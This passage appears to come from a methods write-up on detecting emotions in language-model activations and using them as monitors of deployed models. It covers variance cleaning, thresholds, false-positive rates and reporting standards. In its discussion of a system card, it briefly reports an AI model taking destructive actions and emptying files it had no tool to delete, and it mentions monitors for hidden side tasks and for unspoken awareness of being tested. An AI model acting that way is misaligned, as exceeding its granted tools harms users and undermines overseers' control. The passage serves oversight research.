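The first row shows a large benefit, apparently because removing the dominant component of the neutral variance makes the emotional differences easier to see. At the layers Khan and colleagues chose for their later experiments, that component held more than 99% of the neutral variance. The smaller model has 896 dimensions. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over the others, a direction with a cosine of only 0.05 to the dominant component would get over 800 times as much score variance from that component as from everything else.

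Cleaning did not improve the classifiers, probably because a classifier given all eight scores can weight them so that the dominant component cancels out. Someone who reads only a fear direction can't do that, and so has more to gain from cleaning.

Khan and colleagues warn that cleaning may discard information about sentiment. Accuracy fell slightly in all four comparisons, which is consistent with this but only weak evidence of a serious loss. Their results also show that the 50% rule doesn't determine how much variance is removed. In these models it removed 99% of the neutral variance, and any cutoff from 30% to 70% would have removed the same component. A report should therefore give the number of components removed and the share of variance they held.

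The AUROC figures compare emotional texts with one another, so they measure confusion between emotions, not false positives on neutral text. To measure false positives, a tester could set new thresholds for the raw and cleaned directions so that both detect, say, 80% of frightened passages, then compare their false positive rates on neutral passages not used in the cleaning.

### Why the choice of neutral text matters

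In the original method, the neutral set contains only dialogues with an AI assistant, written without pleasantries or emotionally charged topics. Principal components capture only differences that occur within that set, so if none of the dialogues contains a third-person narrator, a contract or a hazard warning, a direction that responds to those things may still do so after cleaning.

In Hollowell's version, the dialogues cover the same 100 topics as the emotional stories. Matching the topics is of limited help because every emotion already has the same number of stories on every topic. The remaining confounds are more likely to be styles and situations that accompany particular emotions, and emotionally flat exchanges with an assistant contain few of these.

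van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used 40 neutral stories instead. They applied the same 50% rule to two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Neutral stories vary in setting, plot and narration, so this version has a better chance of removing differences between kinds of fiction. It has less chance of removing anything specific to chats or code. Forty texts can also supply at most 39 components, and estimates from so few may be unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues don't compare neutral stories with neutral dialogues, so the advantage for fiction is only a plausible guess.

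Their method also differs in a second way: as they describe it, they remove the neutral components from each emotion's average activation without first subtracting the average over all emotions. This doesn't affect their main analysis, which looks at how the 171 vectors differ, but it matters for a detector. Whatever the vectors have in common stays in each of them unless it lies along a neutral component, so a "fear" vector made this way could score highly on many kinds of text simply because they resemble stories.

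A neutral set with equal amounts of fiction, chat, news, manuals, legal text and code would cover more confounds. It could still miss subtler ones, because the largest differences, such as those between code and prose, may account for all of the 50% of variance removed.

### Removing a known trigger

If a test has already shown that a genre or a word raises the score, the tester can remove that effect directly. Let $t$ be the average activation on neutral passages with the trigger minus the average on matched passages without it. The corrected direction is

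$$v_e'=v_e-\frac{v_e\cdot t}{t\cdot t}\,t .$$

Since $v_e'\cdot t=0$, the two groups have the same average score. The groups could be neutral fiction and neutral manuals on the same topics to correct for genre, or sentences about kernel panics and kernel updates to correct for word choice.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal error rates, because one group's scores may vary more. The correction may also fail on trigger words that weren't used to compute $t$, so the tester should hold some out for testing. It will also weaken the direction's response to emotional text if a word such as "panic" moves the activation in a similar way in a technical manual and in a message from a frightened person.

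Another option is to add neutral passages with trigger words to the texts from which the direction is computed. If these passages form one more class alongside the 171 emotions, the average subtracted from each emotion moves only 1/172 of the distance to the new passages, and the "afraid" direction barely changes. Giving the neutral passages half the weight in that average would have a much larger effect, but it would also bring general differences between emotional and neutral text into the direction, so "afraid" might respond more to anger.

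Keeman's classifier succeeded on vivid neutral narratives, so neutral examples are worth trying, but the study didn't compare the classifier with directions made from emotional text alone.

### Averaging, thresholds and weak activations

Averaging scores over a window of tokens protects against isolated high scores on digits, commas and other odd tokens, but how well it works depends on the window's length. Suppose a 20-token sentence expressing fear raises each token's score by 2 standard deviations, and the scores of any two tokens have a correlation of 0.1. The table shows how far this sentence, or a single stray token at 12 standard deviations, would move the average, in standard deviations of that average.

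| Window | Frightened sentence | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.0 | 12 |
| 20 tokens | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 500 tokens | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Averaging over 20 tokens distinguishes the sentence from the stray token, but averaging over 500 tokens hides both. Averaging does not reduce activation caused by something that affects the whole passage, such as genre or the direction's offset.

Setting a separate threshold for each direction deals with the offsets, but false positives still add up when someone monitors many directions at once. With 171 directions and a 1% false positive rate for each, 82% of neutral texts would trigger at least one direction if the errors were independent. Related directions share many false positives, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

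Dividing the 1% among the directions would allow each a rate of about 0.006%. Setting each threshold at the highest neutral score would then require about 51,000 independent neutral texts. Standardizing the directions, recording only the highest of the 171 scores for each text, and setting one threshold on that number gives the same guarantee with 299 texts. However, a direction with unusually heavy tails can raise the threshold for all the others.

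For autoencoder features, the simplest remedy is to ignore weak activations. A cutoff based on the feature's maximum discards many correct activations, as in the earlier hypothetical example. It also tends to rise with the size of the corpus, because a larger corpus is more likely to contain an extreme value. A cutoff set at a high percentile of the feature's values on neutral text is more stable.

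### Watching deployed models

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion directions to monitor models in real time. Strong activation of the "desperate" or "angry" direction could trigger extra scrutiny of the model's output, a human review, or an attempt to calm the model's internal state.

When a direction is used as a monitor, an alarm can be useless even if the reading is correct. Sofroniew and colleagues ran some of their directions over transcripts from the model's training and examined the transcripts with the highest activation. Most of the activations came from text that was meant to be emotional, such as role-play, or from emotional material that the model was reading. Other cases are hard to grade, such as when the "panicked" direction activated as the assistant counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. A monitor's error report should therefore count alarms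 on text without the emotion separately from alarms on emotion that has nothing to do with the model's own conduct.

Colored transcripts can also mislead. In many of their figures, Sofroniew and colleagues scale the colors to the 99th percentile of activation within the same transcript, so even a bland transcript would have some deep red words. This scale is fine for showing where a score rises, but not for deciding whether it is high. For their blackmail experiments, they standardized the scores against more than 6,000 transcripts, so those scores do show whether activation is high relative to other transcripts.

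Monitoring is even harder when the emotion is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that language-model monitors rated the assistant's apparent emotion as strongly negative in at most 0.01% of cases. If an emotion direction caught every such case with a false positive rate of 1%, only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low would take roughly 30,000 independent neutral texts with no alarms.

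### Controls in the Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic used emotion directions in several parts of the card, with different controls:

- **Questions about the model's circumstances.** The researchers read the scores just before the model answered 450 questions on subjects such as being shut down. They subtracted the scores for plain factual questions and compared the result with messages from mildly distressed users. The subtraction removes the offset and much of the effect of the chat format.
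- **Destructive actions.** They compared the turns before a destructive command with the turns before a harmless pause for thought in similar transcripts. Positive emotions scored higher before the destructive commands, so coding sessions in general can't explain the difference.
- **Repeated failure.** They plotted standardized scores, averaged over 500 or 2,000 tokens, through two long failed tasks. In one, a tool returned nothing 847 times and the "desperate" score gradually built up. The card shows no equally long successful session for comparison. The model also wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", so the word itself may have contributed.

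The first two controls work well for comparing averages, but they don't show how often an individual reading is wrong. The sections on emotion directions give no false positive rate, though Anthropic reports such figures for other detectors in the same card. A monitor for hidden side tasks wrongly flagged about 2% of benign runs. Another method, which turns activations into written descriptions, found unspoken awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal use. Anthropic adds that spurious detections might be more common in higher-stakes conversations. Running the emotion directions over the same ordinary sessions would be an obvious next step.

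The closest thing to a check on individual readings is a comparison with a language-model judge that scored the emotion expressed in the model's answers. Correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, so the two measures shared only 3% to 21% of their variance. They sometimes disagreed when the model described an emotion without expressing it. One answer included the phrase "Not distress exactly", and the depression-related directions scored two standard deviations above their average while the judge gave a very low score. The high scores are false positives if the directions are meant to detect expressed emotion, but they may be correct if the directions are meant to detect the broad concept.

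Anthropic cautions that the directions respond to the emotions of any character, mostly reflect the immediate context, and aren't evidence about subjective experience. Peiris argues that readings during misbehavior may also reflect the situation instead of an emotion.

The card describes a more complete way of handling false alarms for autoencoder features. The researchers flagged training transcripts in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. They reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. The card doesn't give the share of flags they discarded, which would have provided a rough idea of how often the features caused false alarms.

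One case that Anthropic kept after its review shows why the definition of off-target activation still matters. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing activated while the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, but a judge looking for expressed guilt in the transcript might well call the activation off-target.

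### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the measurement and work out what it implies for other text. The table gives an example report for a hypothetical fear direction, with invented numbers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Fear that the text expresses, attributes to someone or would evoke; bare mentions don't count |
| Detector | Model, layer, source of the stories, 12 neutral components removed (52% of neutral variance) |
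| Unit | Passage of about 200 tokens, scored by its highest 20-token average |
| Threshold | Set to flag 1% of 1,000 separate neutral passages |
| Neutral corpus | 3,000 new passages, 500 per genre, each checked by two readers |
| False positives by genre | Fiction 4.0%, chat 2.4%, news 1.2%, manuals 1.0%, legal text 0.4%, code 0%; average 1.5% |
| False positives by kind of word | Danger words in technical use 12%, quoted emotion words 7% |
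| Sensitivity | 62% of 400 frightened forum posts |
| Base rate | At 1%, specificity would be 29% |
| Judge validation | Judge reports fear in 93% of passages that people call frightened, and in 6% of those that describe danger without fear |
| Random-direction control | Flags 1.3% of fiction, 1.2% of danger-word passages and 2% of frightened posts |

Each rate also needs an error bar that accounts for clustering. For example, the measured rate of zero for code is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

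The random directions need their own thresholds, set on the same neutral passages. This gives them about the same overall false positive rate as the fear direction, so the useful comparison is by genre and kind of word. Here the random directions flag far less fiction and far fewer danger words than the fear direction does, so those errors are specific to the fear direction.

Khan and colleagues point out that an emotion direction that outperforms directions drawn uniformly from the whole space may not outperform other directions derived from data. A stricter control is to shuffle the emotion labels on the stories and recompute the directions. The recomputed directions come from the same stories but have no consistent connection to fear.
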